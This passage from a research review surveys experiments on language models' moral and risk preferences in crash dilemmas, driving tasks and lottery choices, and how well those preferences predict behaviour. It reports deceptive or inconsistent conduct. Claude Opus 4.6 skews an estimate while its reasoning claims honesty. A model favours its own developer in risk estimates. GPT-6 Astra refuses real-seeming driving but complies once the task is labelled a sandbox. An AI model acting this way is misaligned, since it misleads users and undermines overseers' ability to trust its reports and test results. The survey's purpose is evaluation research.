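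Unlike ordinary crash dilemmas, the formula also lets researchers compare a victim's characteristics with an amount of risk. Making all of the passengers young instead of none of them raised GPT-4's score about as much as adding 20 percentage points to their fatality risk. Making all of them female instead of none had the same effect as adding about 10 points. A designer who wants a car to ignore age and gender could use these figures to see how much extra risk a model would accept because of those traits.

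It is less clear whether GPT-4 combined risk with group size. If a system compares expected deaths, an extra 10 percentage points of risk should matter three times as much for six people as for two. In the fitted formula, the ratio is about 1.5 for pedestrians and 1.1 for passengers, which suggests that GPT-4 mostly considered risk and group size separately. These estimates are imprecise because expected deaths are correlated with both risk and group size, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

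A second analysis by Xu and colleagues suggests, unlike the first, that GPT-4 multiplied the fatality risks by the number of people. They fitted a decision tree, which predicts choices by repeatedly dividing the scenarios with yes-or-no conditions. Expected pedestrian deaths were the most useful feature for predicting GPT-4's choices, followed by the pedestrians' behaviour and expected passenger deaths, while group size alone had no importance. One branch predicts that GPT-4 saves the passengers when their expected deaths exceed 3, the pedestrians' expected deaths do not exceed 2.8, at least half of the passengers are young, and the pedestrians' behaviour has the higher value. In this design, expected passenger deaths exceed 3 only when there are six passengers with a 60 percent risk of death. Both analyses find that the fatality risks influenced GPT-4.

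GPT-4's varied answers make it easier to study, but the variation is not a merit in itself. Some of it came from the victims' gender, and much of it still left more of the expected deaths on the passengers' side. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, regard the variation as a sign of more sophisticated moral reasoning.

### Merging, yielding and overtaking

In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) asked models about four everyday driving situations rather than brake failures, and gave them an aggressive, a neutral and a conservative option for each.

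| Situation | Aggressive | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a freeway | Force a way in, even if others must brake hard | Signal and see whether the other driver yields | Slow down and merge behind |
| Another car wants to merge | Keep speed and lane | Hold position but back off if pressed | Make room early |
| Behind a cyclist | Honk lightly and overtake | Close the gap and watch the cyclist's response | Stay behind |
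| Pedestrian near a crosswalk | Keep speed | Slow down but keep moving forward | Slow sharply or stop |

For each situation, the researchers drew 1,500 random combinations of circumstances such as weather, speeds, gaps and the type of vehicle. They divided these among GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, with prompts in English, Chinese or French. The model picked an option and gave a reason. The researchers then estimated the effect of each circumstance with an ordered logit model. This works like the formula for GPT-4 but has two cut-off points on the score, one between aggressive and neutral and the other between neutral and conservative.

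The prompts did not give the probability of a crash. A prompt might describe a car travelling at 80 km/h in the rain with 50 metres of space ahead, and the model had to estimate the danger from those details. This task is closer to uncertainty in the strict sense than anything in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

The conservative option was the most common choice in three of the four situations. The models chose it in 41 percent of cases when merging, 63 percent when another car wanted to merge and 75 percent when behind a cyclist. Rain raised the probability of waiting instead of merging by roughly 60 percentage points. GPT-4o was more cautious than the other two models in all three situations.

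Rider urgency had a strong effect in the opposite direction. The passenger was either in no hurry, late for work or in need of a hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in urgency (a little less than one of these steps) made a forced merge about 19 points more likely. Urgency also made the models more assertive when another car wanted to merge and when they were behind a cyclist.

The language models were about 8 percentage points more likely to stay behind the cyclist when the cyclist was a child rather than an adult. On the scale of the fitted statistical model, changing the trip from non-urgent to a hospital trip had about three times as large an effect in the opposite direction, towards overtaking. The language models were therefore trading off the passenger's needs against other people's safety, even though they were never asked whose life mattered more.

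Near a crosswalk, GPT-4o and Llama chose the neutral option every time, and DeepSeek did so in 1,428 of 1,500 cases. That total is odd, because the researchers describe dividing 1,500 cases among all three models. The neutral option keeps the car moving, and a more protective one was available, yet Bao and colleagues interpret the choice as a shared priority for pedestrian safety. The cases included children, pedestrians looking at their phones, people already walking towards the crossing, speeds of 25 or 50 km/h and distances as short as 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a second. Giving the same answer in all these conditions is consistent, but it resembles the unvarying answers of GPT-4o Mini and Mistral-Large and gives no sign that the model was adjusting to danger.

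The language of the prompt also affected the models' choices. French prompts made a forced merge about 14 points more likely than English ones, and Chinese prompts about 11 points. When the car was behind a cyclist, English prompts again produced more caution than the other two. When another driver wanted to merge, English prompts produced more caution than French ones, but the paper's text and its table of coefficients contradict each other on whether Chinese prompts produced more or less caution than English. Translating the prompts back into English revealed no important differences in meaning or tone. Bao and colleagues suggest that developers may do most of their safety training in English, or that French texts may reflect more assertive driving, but their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

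No vehicle moved in any of these cases. Bao and colleagues point out that "merge forcefully" is an intention rather than a path, so a simulator would need another program to turn it into steering and acceleration. The manoeuvre might be physically impossible at the car's current speed. The planning software might also make the merge less forceful to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles, and the car's behaviour would then reflect the planner's limits more than the model's choice.

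### GPT-4o in both experiments

Both studies tested GPT-4o. In the crash dilemmas, it nearly always protected pedestrians rather than passengers. Near a crosswalk, where stopping would have delayed the passengers only slightly, it always kept the car moving. These answers are compatible, since a system can rank pedestrians above passengers and still accept a small chance of hitting one. But a tester who had seen only the dilemma answers would probably have expected it to stop.

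The crash dilemmas would also have been misleading about how the models treat passengers. GPT-4o rarely chose to save passengers even when their chance of death was 60 percent, which suggests that it gives their interests little weight. In ordinary traffic, however, the three models, taken together, drove more assertively when the passenger was just late for work. The passenger's interests affected the choice when the risk to others was unstated, but hardly did when the text described pedestrians dying.

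The traffic questions measure how readily a model creates danger, but not how much worse it rates a crash with five victims than a crash with one. They also don't reveal a switching probability, because a model that forces its way into traffic may assign a low probability to a collision or may give the risk little weight. A combined test would state the chance of a collision and the number of people exposed, and would let the car brake, wait or go.

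### From text to a moving car

No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's answers to crash dilemmas with how the same model drives in a simulator, but several related experiments test parts of that connection.

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its scenario, a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. In an earlier study, most experts on automated vehicles recommended overtaking anyway when the road was clear. GPT-4.1 never overtook in 30 runs when the prompt described only its role. It often overtook once the prompt listed 13 considerations, such as safety, legality, comfort and efficiency, with avoiding physical harm first.

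The researchers then added an oncoming car and varied the time before a collision as a graded measure of danger. In their fitted model, GPT-4.1's probability of overtaking rose from 12 to 74 percent as this time increased from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, so it responded to risk in the expected direction. But a passenger in a hurry made it less likely to overtake, whereas Bao and colleagues found that urgency made their models more likely to. The effect of urgency did not carry over from one written test about a cyclist to another, although the tests used different models and prompts.

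Suryana and colleagues also connected GPT-4.1 to a car in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind when another car was coming. This behavior matched the model's written answers, but only those in the same format.

| Situation | Overtakes, long explanation | Overtakes, brief explanation | Car in the simulator, brief explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
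| Clear road | 77% | 97% | overtakes |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds away | 93% | 0% | stays behind |

A tester who let the model explain itself at length would have predicted the wrong manoeuvre for the oncoming car. The agreement in the last two columns is also a weak test of whether answers predict behaviour, because the simulated car carried out the model's answer to much the same question. The agreement does show that a car can execute these choices.

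Other driving models produce written reasoning and a path together, and the reasoning may not control the path. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator by replacing a model's reasoning with other text. For a model called ORION, one explanation for braking shortened the predicted three-second path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's reasoning usually agreed with its driving, but the text influenced the path regardless of its meaning.

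Alpamayo v1.5, a model whose training included a step to align its reasoning with its actions, behaved very differently. When the inserted text described a car in the way, though the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less than normal in about six seconds. The simulator may exaggerate this effect, since its images differ from the real-world footage on which Alpamayo was trained. An answer to a crash dilemma would be more likely to matter for Alpamayo's driving than for ORION's, but this is a conjecture because Nguyen and colleagues included no dilemmas.

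GPT-4o Mini, one of the models that always saved the pedestrians, has also been part of a real emergency system. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same version further on more than 50 collision cases and had it choose among eight responses, including full braking, sudden lane changes and a controlled skid. Separate software first estimated how hard each obstacle was to avoid, given what the car could still do, and passed the model a score between 0 and 1. This score is not the probability of a crash or any other outcome.

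In their main example, a truck runs a yellow light while pedestrians are crossing. The system skids the car sideways so that the truck hits the car's rear, which protects the cabin and keeps the car from hitting the pedestrians. A crash dilemma would have offered only a choice between protecting the passengers and protecting the pedestrians. The additional training may also have changed the preferences that Xu and colleagues measured, and nobody has published the trained version's answers to crash dilemmas.

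Newer general-purpose models can control a car directly, at least at low speed. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four of them drove a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot, with a human ready to brake. The models received camera images and set the steering and speed. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, and no other model got past 45 percent of the course.

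Most failures came from misreading the road rather than from the models' values. In eight of the 11 attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. The car also kept moving while the models generated their responses. With GPT-6 Astra, it typically travelled about 4 metres between the last image the model received and its next command. Answers to crash dilemmas cannot predict these errors, because a dilemma specifies exactly where everyone is and the situation doesn't change while the model responds.

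GPT-6 Astra was less likely to drive when the task sounded real. During development it often refused when the instructions or the car's data emphasised that the vehicle was physical, and assurances about the safety driver only made it refuse sooner. It drove on every attempt after Ramabadran and colleagues removed most references to the stakes and put the word "sandbox" in the name of the control software. Dilemma tests often make the task sound even less real. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts crash dilemmas for language models, and its instructions state that the experiment is hypothetical and that "No one is actually harmed." A model that behaves differently when a car seems real may not follow the preferences it expressed in a test described as hypothetical.

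## Language models choosing between lotteries

A crash dilemma shows which of two outcomes a language model prefers, but not by how much. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) estimated the strength of models' preferences from thousands of forced choices, then tested whether these estimates matched the models' choices between lotteries. Its results are the strongest evidence that choices between guaranteed outcomes predict choices under risk.

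### From forced choices to utilities

The study used 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues showed a language model two of them at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each event. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only 8,965, mostly pairs that seemed close in utility. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

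They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

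where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 0.9 and 0.3 and both variances are 0.18, the gap of 0.6 is divided by √0.36 = 0.6. The result is Φ(1), so the language model picks x 84 percent of the time. Fitting works in the other direction, by searching for the 500 means and 500 variances that best reproduce the recorded choices.

The utilities fitted for GPT-4o correctly predicted its preferred outcome in 92.0 percent of pairs left out of the fitting. For a simulated model that answered at random, the figure was 50.3 percent. The fit was generally better for more capable models.

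### Why the noise matters

In the first version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that consistent preferences between outcomes determine utilities up to a positive affine transformation. Only the zero and the unit would be arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and one gap between utilities could meaningfully be twice another. Later versions use "monotonic" instead, which allows any change that keeps the utilities in the same order. The correction is right, so the sizes of these gaps come entirely from how often the language model picks each outcome and from the assumed form of the noise.

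To see how much depends on the noise, suppose two language models choose how many lives to save. The first gives every life equal weight, and its noise grows in proportion to the number of lives. The second weighs outcomes by the logarithm of the number of lives saved, and its noise is constant. Each has just enough noise that it saves ten people rather than five in 84 percent of its answers.

| | Equal value per life, growing noise | Logarithmic value, constant noise |
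|---|---|---|
| Saves 10 over 5 | 84% | 84% |
| Saves 25 over 5 | 96% | 99% |
| Chance of saving 25 (otherwise 1) that is as good as saving 5 for certain | 17% | 50% |

The models in the first two rows are hard to tell apart with 20 answers per pair, but the first would take the gamble at a 20 percent chance of success and the second would refuse it at 40 percent. A researcher who misjudged the noise would predict the models' rankings correctly but get their attitudes to risk wrong.

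Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' utilities for different numbers of lives very well. This could mean that each additional life adds less value for the models, or that their answers are noisier when the numbers are large.

The estimated distances between utilities may be least reliable when a model's answers to a crash dilemma are most predictable. Six deaths are only slightly worse than five, but a model that can compare the two numbers will choose five every time. The Thurstonian formula treats the noise in the two utilities as independent, so it can fit unanimous answers only with a gap that is large relative to the noise.

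### The expected-utility test

Choices between lotteries can show whether the utility distances between outcomes are right. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists four conditions that together imply expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The first two require a complete ranking without cycles, which can be tested with choices between guaranteed outcomes. Testing the other two requires lotteries. Continuity requires that, for any three ranked outcomes, there is a probability at which the preference switches between the middle outcome and a lottery over the best and worst. Independence requires that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third outcome.

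Mazeika and colleagues had the language models compare lotteries in the same A-or-B format and fitted a utility to each lottery. They then compared this utility with the probability-weighted average of the fitted utilities of the lottery's outcomes. The two are equal if the model follows expected utility theory.

Suppose the fitted utilities are 1 for no deaths, 0.6 for one death and -1 for five deaths. A lottery with a 15 percent chance of five deaths, and otherwise none, should have a utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (-1) = 0.70. This is higher than 0.6, so the model should choose the lottery over one certain death. If the lottery's own fitted utility is 0.65, the error is 0.05 and the model still chooses the lottery, as predicted. If it is 0.45, the error is 0.25 and the model chooses the certain death instead.

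The average error fell steadily as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, rather than by number of parameters, although they describe the trend as an effect of scale. For lotteries with stated probabilities, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and average error was -0.87.

In other lotteries, the model had to infer the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible winners, weighted by their chances. The correlation between capability and error was weaker here, at -0.68, though the errors were not necessarily larger. This result is more relevant to driving, where nobody tells the system the chance of a collision. But the errors are harder to interpret, because a model may misjudge the candidates'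 chances or weigh them inconsistently.

For stated probabilities, the average error, which a correlation does not measure, was roughly 1.0 for the weakest models and 0.3 for the strongest. The fitted utilities lie between about -3 and 3, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1. With that spread, if the utilities of lotteries were unrelated to those of their outcomes, the average error for even gambles between two outcomes would also be about 1. The strongest models therefore did much better than chance. But an error of 0.3 would be enough to reverse the choice in the example above, where the options differed by only 0.1. The fitted utilities should predict choices well when one option is much better, but poorly near the switching probability.

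Uneven lotteries are a better test of whether a model takes the odds into account, especially lotteries with the small probabilities that matter in traffic. One of the paper's examples is a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. A model that ignored the percentages and averaged the two outcomes would pass this test, but in the example with five deaths it would give the lottery a utility of 0 instead of 0.70.

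Some of the improvement with capability may come from better arithmetic. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) gave 14 models questions about rational choice that had correct answers, including expected-utility problems about job offers and medical devices. Across the whole benchmark, models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably do better than guessing. A model that cannot work out which lottery is better will have a large error even if its preferences among the outcomes are perfectly stable.

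Expected utility theory also fails to describe some models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma 2 9B among gambles with three outcomes and found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory reproduced the pattern. Mazeika and colleagues had tested the same model too, so their overall trend does not necessarily hold for any particular model.

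No one seems to have independently repeated the lottery test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a new Thurstonian fit and checks that saving more members of the same group receives a higher utility. This is a sensible check on the ranking, but both models in the table above would pass it. Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so current models should have smaller errors if the trend has continued.

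### Order, format and hypothetical options

Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options can hide inconsistency, as Wasson and colleagues showed for moral rankings. But Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking the same label. GPT-4o, for example, answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. Averaging turns the $3,000 answers into an even split, and utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted other choices better.

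The example shows that a model can favour one label and still have real preferences. It doesn't prove that the model picks A to express indifference, because an arbitrary habit of picking A would also decide only the close cases and cancel out in averaging. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains how token probabilities can reveal such a habit. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the first, each label should get half the probability.

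For forecasting a system's choices, the cause of an order effect matters less than the range of cases it affects. For some amounts between $1,000 and $10,000, GPT-4o's answer depends on the order of the options. The same could happen over some range of probabilities when the choice is between one certain death and a risk to five people. If so, data averaged over both orders would give the wrong probability for when the model switches its choice in a product that always lists the options in the same order.

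Forcing a choice can also create preferences that disappear when the model can decline to choose. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

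Experiments on other questions have found very different effects from offering models a neutral option. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances, and they did so in 48 to 100 percent of cases when asked for their stated preferences. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports much smaller effects in tests of social bias, where a neutral option rarely shifted preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When those models did choose an option, their preferences closely matched their forced choices. A neutral option therefore affects some forecasts much more than others, so its effect on choices about deaths has to be measured.

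The lottery test also compares two numbers that come from the same kind of question. If a model has a quirk in how it answers A-or-B questions, the quirk can affect both the lottery and its outcomes, and the test will still find them consistent. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether utilities changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed their labels or placed them after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the utilities from different versions were highly correlated. This is good evidence against simple formatting effects, but every version still used forced choices. Utilities can also be highly correlated over hundreds of outcomes even if some close outcomes switch order.

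They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The strongest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but predictions from the utilities would still often have been wrong.

All of these options were hypothetical, and a language model cannot use a kayak or spend $5,000. The prompt also presents the options as observations about the world without saying what the world was like before. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model might assign little utility to news that cancer has been cured if it believes this has already happened. The fitted utility of "five people die" could likewise depend on how many deaths the model assumed would happen anyway. A car's choice changes who dies relative to a known situation,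 so a test for driving should state that situation.

### The same deaths in different words

A model that has one utility for each outcome should make the same choice whether a question counts the survivors or the dead. The classic test, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns 600 people threatened by a disease. A safe programme saves 200 of them, which is the same as letting 400 die. A gamble has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the safe programme when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier studies that found effects of similar size in language models, and sometimes larger ones in models trained to follow instructions.

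*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which models could read up to four of seven cards with more information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The models chose the safe option more often when the question described it in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. More information did not remove this effect for most of the models, and gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points remained in two of the six. Where the gap shrank, it may be because most of the cards counted against the gamble.

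A gap that large makes any forecast based on a single wording unreliable. A tester could fit one utility function to answers about "200 people are saved" and another to answers about "400 people die", and the two would predict different choices about the same gamble. Crash dilemmas usually describe who dies, whereas a driving system might receive a probability that a pedestrian survives.

The wording of a probability can also change the advice models give about risk. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions and stated the same probability either as a gain or as a loss, as when a 90 percent chance of survival is described as a 10 percent chance of death. The category of the recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of the complete groups of questions. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and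 few were direct reversals. Converting the probabilities to a standard form greatly reduced the effect, so a designer could do this before passing the question to the model.

Information cards may be unnecessary for models that reason before they answer. The experiment with the cards excluded these models because Ge and colleagues had already found them largely insensitive to whether a choice was worded in terms of gains or losses.

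### Are some models more cautious than others?

If each model had a stable attitude to risk, a tester could measure it in one setting and use it to predict the model's choices in another. An early study, *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), gave little reason to expect such stability. It offered nine models choices between a gamble and a sure amount of money, but analysed only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the two with a consistent switching point as the sure amount changed. Both were less averse to risk than people when they could win money, but when they could lose it, GPT-4 avoided risk and GPT-4 Turbo sought it. A test that offered only winnings would have missed this difference, which matters for crash dilemmas because deaths are losses.

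Ross and colleagues also estimated how the two models weighted probabilities, using a formula from prospect theory:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

When φ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When φ is 0.6, a 15 percent chance gets a weight of about 0.23, enough to reverse the counting system's choice. GPT-4 Turbo overweighted small chances of loss more than people do. But in the betting task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models treated unlikely events as less likely than they were. A car would be too cautious about rare collisions if it made the first error and not cautious enough if it made the second.

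In that betting task, GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek models were strongly risk-seeking. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used lotteries from transport surveys in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and found both models it tested more risk-averse than the people surveyed. All of these results depend on the task and model version, and none of the tasks involved deaths.

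*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence of stability. The researchers gave six recent models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients need treatment, and investing money. In each task, the model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive. The researchers could therefore distinguish a model that missed a danger from one that noticed and accepted it.

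Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. Three unrelated rankings of five models would agree only once in 14,400 times, so the match is very unlikely to be luck, even though the researchers left out the sixth model after seeing its results. One of the tasks involved patients' health, which makes the finding more relevant to crash dilemmas than results from money gambles alone.

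The order shows which model is likely to be more cautious in a new setting, but not the probability at which it would switch. The models were less consistent in how strongly they adjusted their actions as the risk rose, and their ranking on this measure changed between tasks. Sun and colleagues started from risky situations, so their study does not show whether answers about deaths that are certain would have produced the same order.

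The sixth model, Grok 4, was the most cautious of all in medicine and investment but the most aggressive in flying the drone. A tester who had seen only its medical and investment results would have wrongly expected it to fly cautiously.

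## From choosing an option to acting on it

Nearly all the lottery experiments ended when the model picked an option from a list. An AI agent also writes, gives advice, estimates quantities and carries out tasks over many steps, so its measured preferences are only useful for forecasting its conduct if they affect these activities too. People's answers can be a weak guide to their actions. In the mouse-shock experiment, hypothetical answers hardly predicted who would press the button. In language models, preferences measured by forced choices predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others.

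### Working for a preferred reward

If a model chooses one outcome over another, we might expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between two outcomes at a time and fitted utilities to its choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. Some outcomes were numbers of people saved, from various countries or religions, and others were numbers of animals saved or political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the models' preferences were very consistent.

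The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. For GPT-5.4 mini, the higher-ranked outcome might be saving 60 people from Indonesia and the lower-ranked one saving one person from Saudi Arabia. Three other models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for, and could declare a tie.

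Zhou and Ackerman also compared texts from prompts that differed in other ways:

| First text | Second text | Comparisons won by the first text, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-ranked reward | Written for a low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Written after an instruction to try hard | Written without that instruction | 76.8% |
| Written by a model told it is "world-class" | Written by a model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
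| Written for a harmful reward | Written with no reward | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred reward, whereas the instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of them. More than half of the comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked rewards were ties, so counting each tie as half a win would bring the result closer to 50 percent.

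The instruction to try hard served as a control. When the same models received it, the same judges noticed the improvement, so the judges could tell better texts from worse ones and the models could write better than they did without it. Offering a preferred reward did not produce this improvement. Texts written for a high-ranked reward were no better than texts from the ordinary prompt without the instruction, winning 48.6 percent of comparisons.

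Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A larger gap in utility between the two rewards did not produce more wins. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 percent for a high-ranked reward, 59.5 percent for a low-ranked one and 57.3 percent with no reward.

When the reward was harmful, however, the models did write worse. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, rather than outcomes from each model's own ranking. The worse writing may therefore reflect a learned reluctance to help with anything harmful. It still shows that a model can respond to a consequence mentioned only in the description of a prize.

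The test does not show whether preferences guide a model's choice of action. A driving model that preferred sparing five people would show it by choosing a different path, and the quality of its essays is weak evidence of what it would choose. The model also received the reward only if its text won, and the odds of winning were unknown. If a model assumed that extra effort would hardly change its chance of winning, or that the sponsor did not exist, even a reward it strongly preferred would give it little reason to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman varied the reward but not the chance of winning it.

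They conclude that a model's coherent preferences are not evidence that it will act on them in other contexts. This is a fair warning about how much effort a model will put in, but it is too broad for behaviour in general, because other experiments have found that preferences clearly affect the advice models give.

### Advice, refusals and estimates

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. The study was done at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Each model compared every pair of recipients and also ranked 36 of them directly. For every model, the ranking derived from the comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the direct ranking.

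In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to support. The models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, they also gave more to those they preferred, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, although the prompt for the advice task acknowledged that the decision was subjective.

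Advice about two recipients is weak evidence that a preference carries over to other tasks, because the question is almost the same as the one that measured the preference. Dividing a sum of money is a better test because the format is different. Refusals, which were not among the options, are the most interesting evidence. Slama and colleagues repeated each question up to 100 times until the model gave a valid answer, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

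The models also answered reading-comprehension questions that would supposedly win money for one of the recipients. Slama and colleagues report that two models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no clear relation. On longer tasks that required the models to work as agents, the researchers found no effect of preferences.

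Like Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that preferences had little or no effect on how well a model worked for a prize. But they found a strong effect on advice, where the answer itself favoured one outcome over another. Choosing between two paths for a car also favours one outcome over another, so the results on advice are more relevant to driving than the results on effort.

Preferences can also affect what a model reports as fact. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In some conversations, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause otherwise. In others, a low estimate would benefit the good cause. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that helped the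 good cause.

In one conversation, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began its reasoning at 54 million, revised the figure several times and settled on 36 million. In that reasoning, it wrote that its answer was honest regardless of how the user had framed the question. A reader who took this reasoning at face value would have thought the estimate was unbiased.

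The effect extends to probability estimates. A user who was considering an investment asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI bubble was to burst. The model gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own developer.

The standard model of choice that Keeling relies on keeps values separate from beliefs, but an AI system that estimates the probabilities itself may underestimate the risks of the option it already favours. Suppose the counting system described earlier, whose switching probability is 20 percent, faces a 22 percent risk that swerving kills five people. It should stay in its lane. But if it were inclined to swerve for some other reason and therefore estimated the risk at 18 percent, it would swerve, and a forecast based on its values and the true risk would be wrong.

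Nobody has shown that this happens in driving, and Betley and colleagues point out that many of the biases they found are small. In the giraffe task, they also inferred the models' values from the same estimates that the values were supposed to explain. Their experiment on leisure activities avoids this problem. They measured each model's preferences first, then asked it in a separate conversation to pick randomly between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they preferred.

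In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, perhaps because completing the transfer directly benefits the recipient, whereas a good essay only improves the chance of a prize. But Slama and colleagues found no effect on agents' performance, so the evidence on effort is mixed.

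Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, offer a way to study a model's beliefs and values together. They ask the model for its decision and for the probabilities of the things it doesn't know, then estimate how much weight on each possible outcome would best explain its decisions. If a driving model swerved unexpectedly, this method could help show whether it had underestimated the danger or given less weight than expected to the safety of the people at risk. A tester should also ask for the probabilities in a conversation that doesn't mention the decision, in case the decision affects the probabilities the model gives.

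### Values inferred from dilemmas

Whereas Slama and colleagues started from preferences about who receives money, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, started from moral dilemmas and tested whether the answers predict harmful behaviour. Their AIRiskDilemmas collection contains 3,000 situations in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, the system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

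Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and identified the values that supported each action. Chiu and colleagues grouped these values into 16 classes, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. If a model chooses to report the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers used all the wins and losses to calculate a rating for each value, as chess federations do for players.

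These ratings differed greatly from the models' answers when asked directly which of two values was more important. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16 in their direct answers but first in their choices. Across all 16 values, the correlation between the two rankings was -0.12 for GPT-4o and -0.32 for Claude. Concrete dilemmas therefore provide information that questions about abstract values do not, though in both cases the model gives an answer rather than taking an action.

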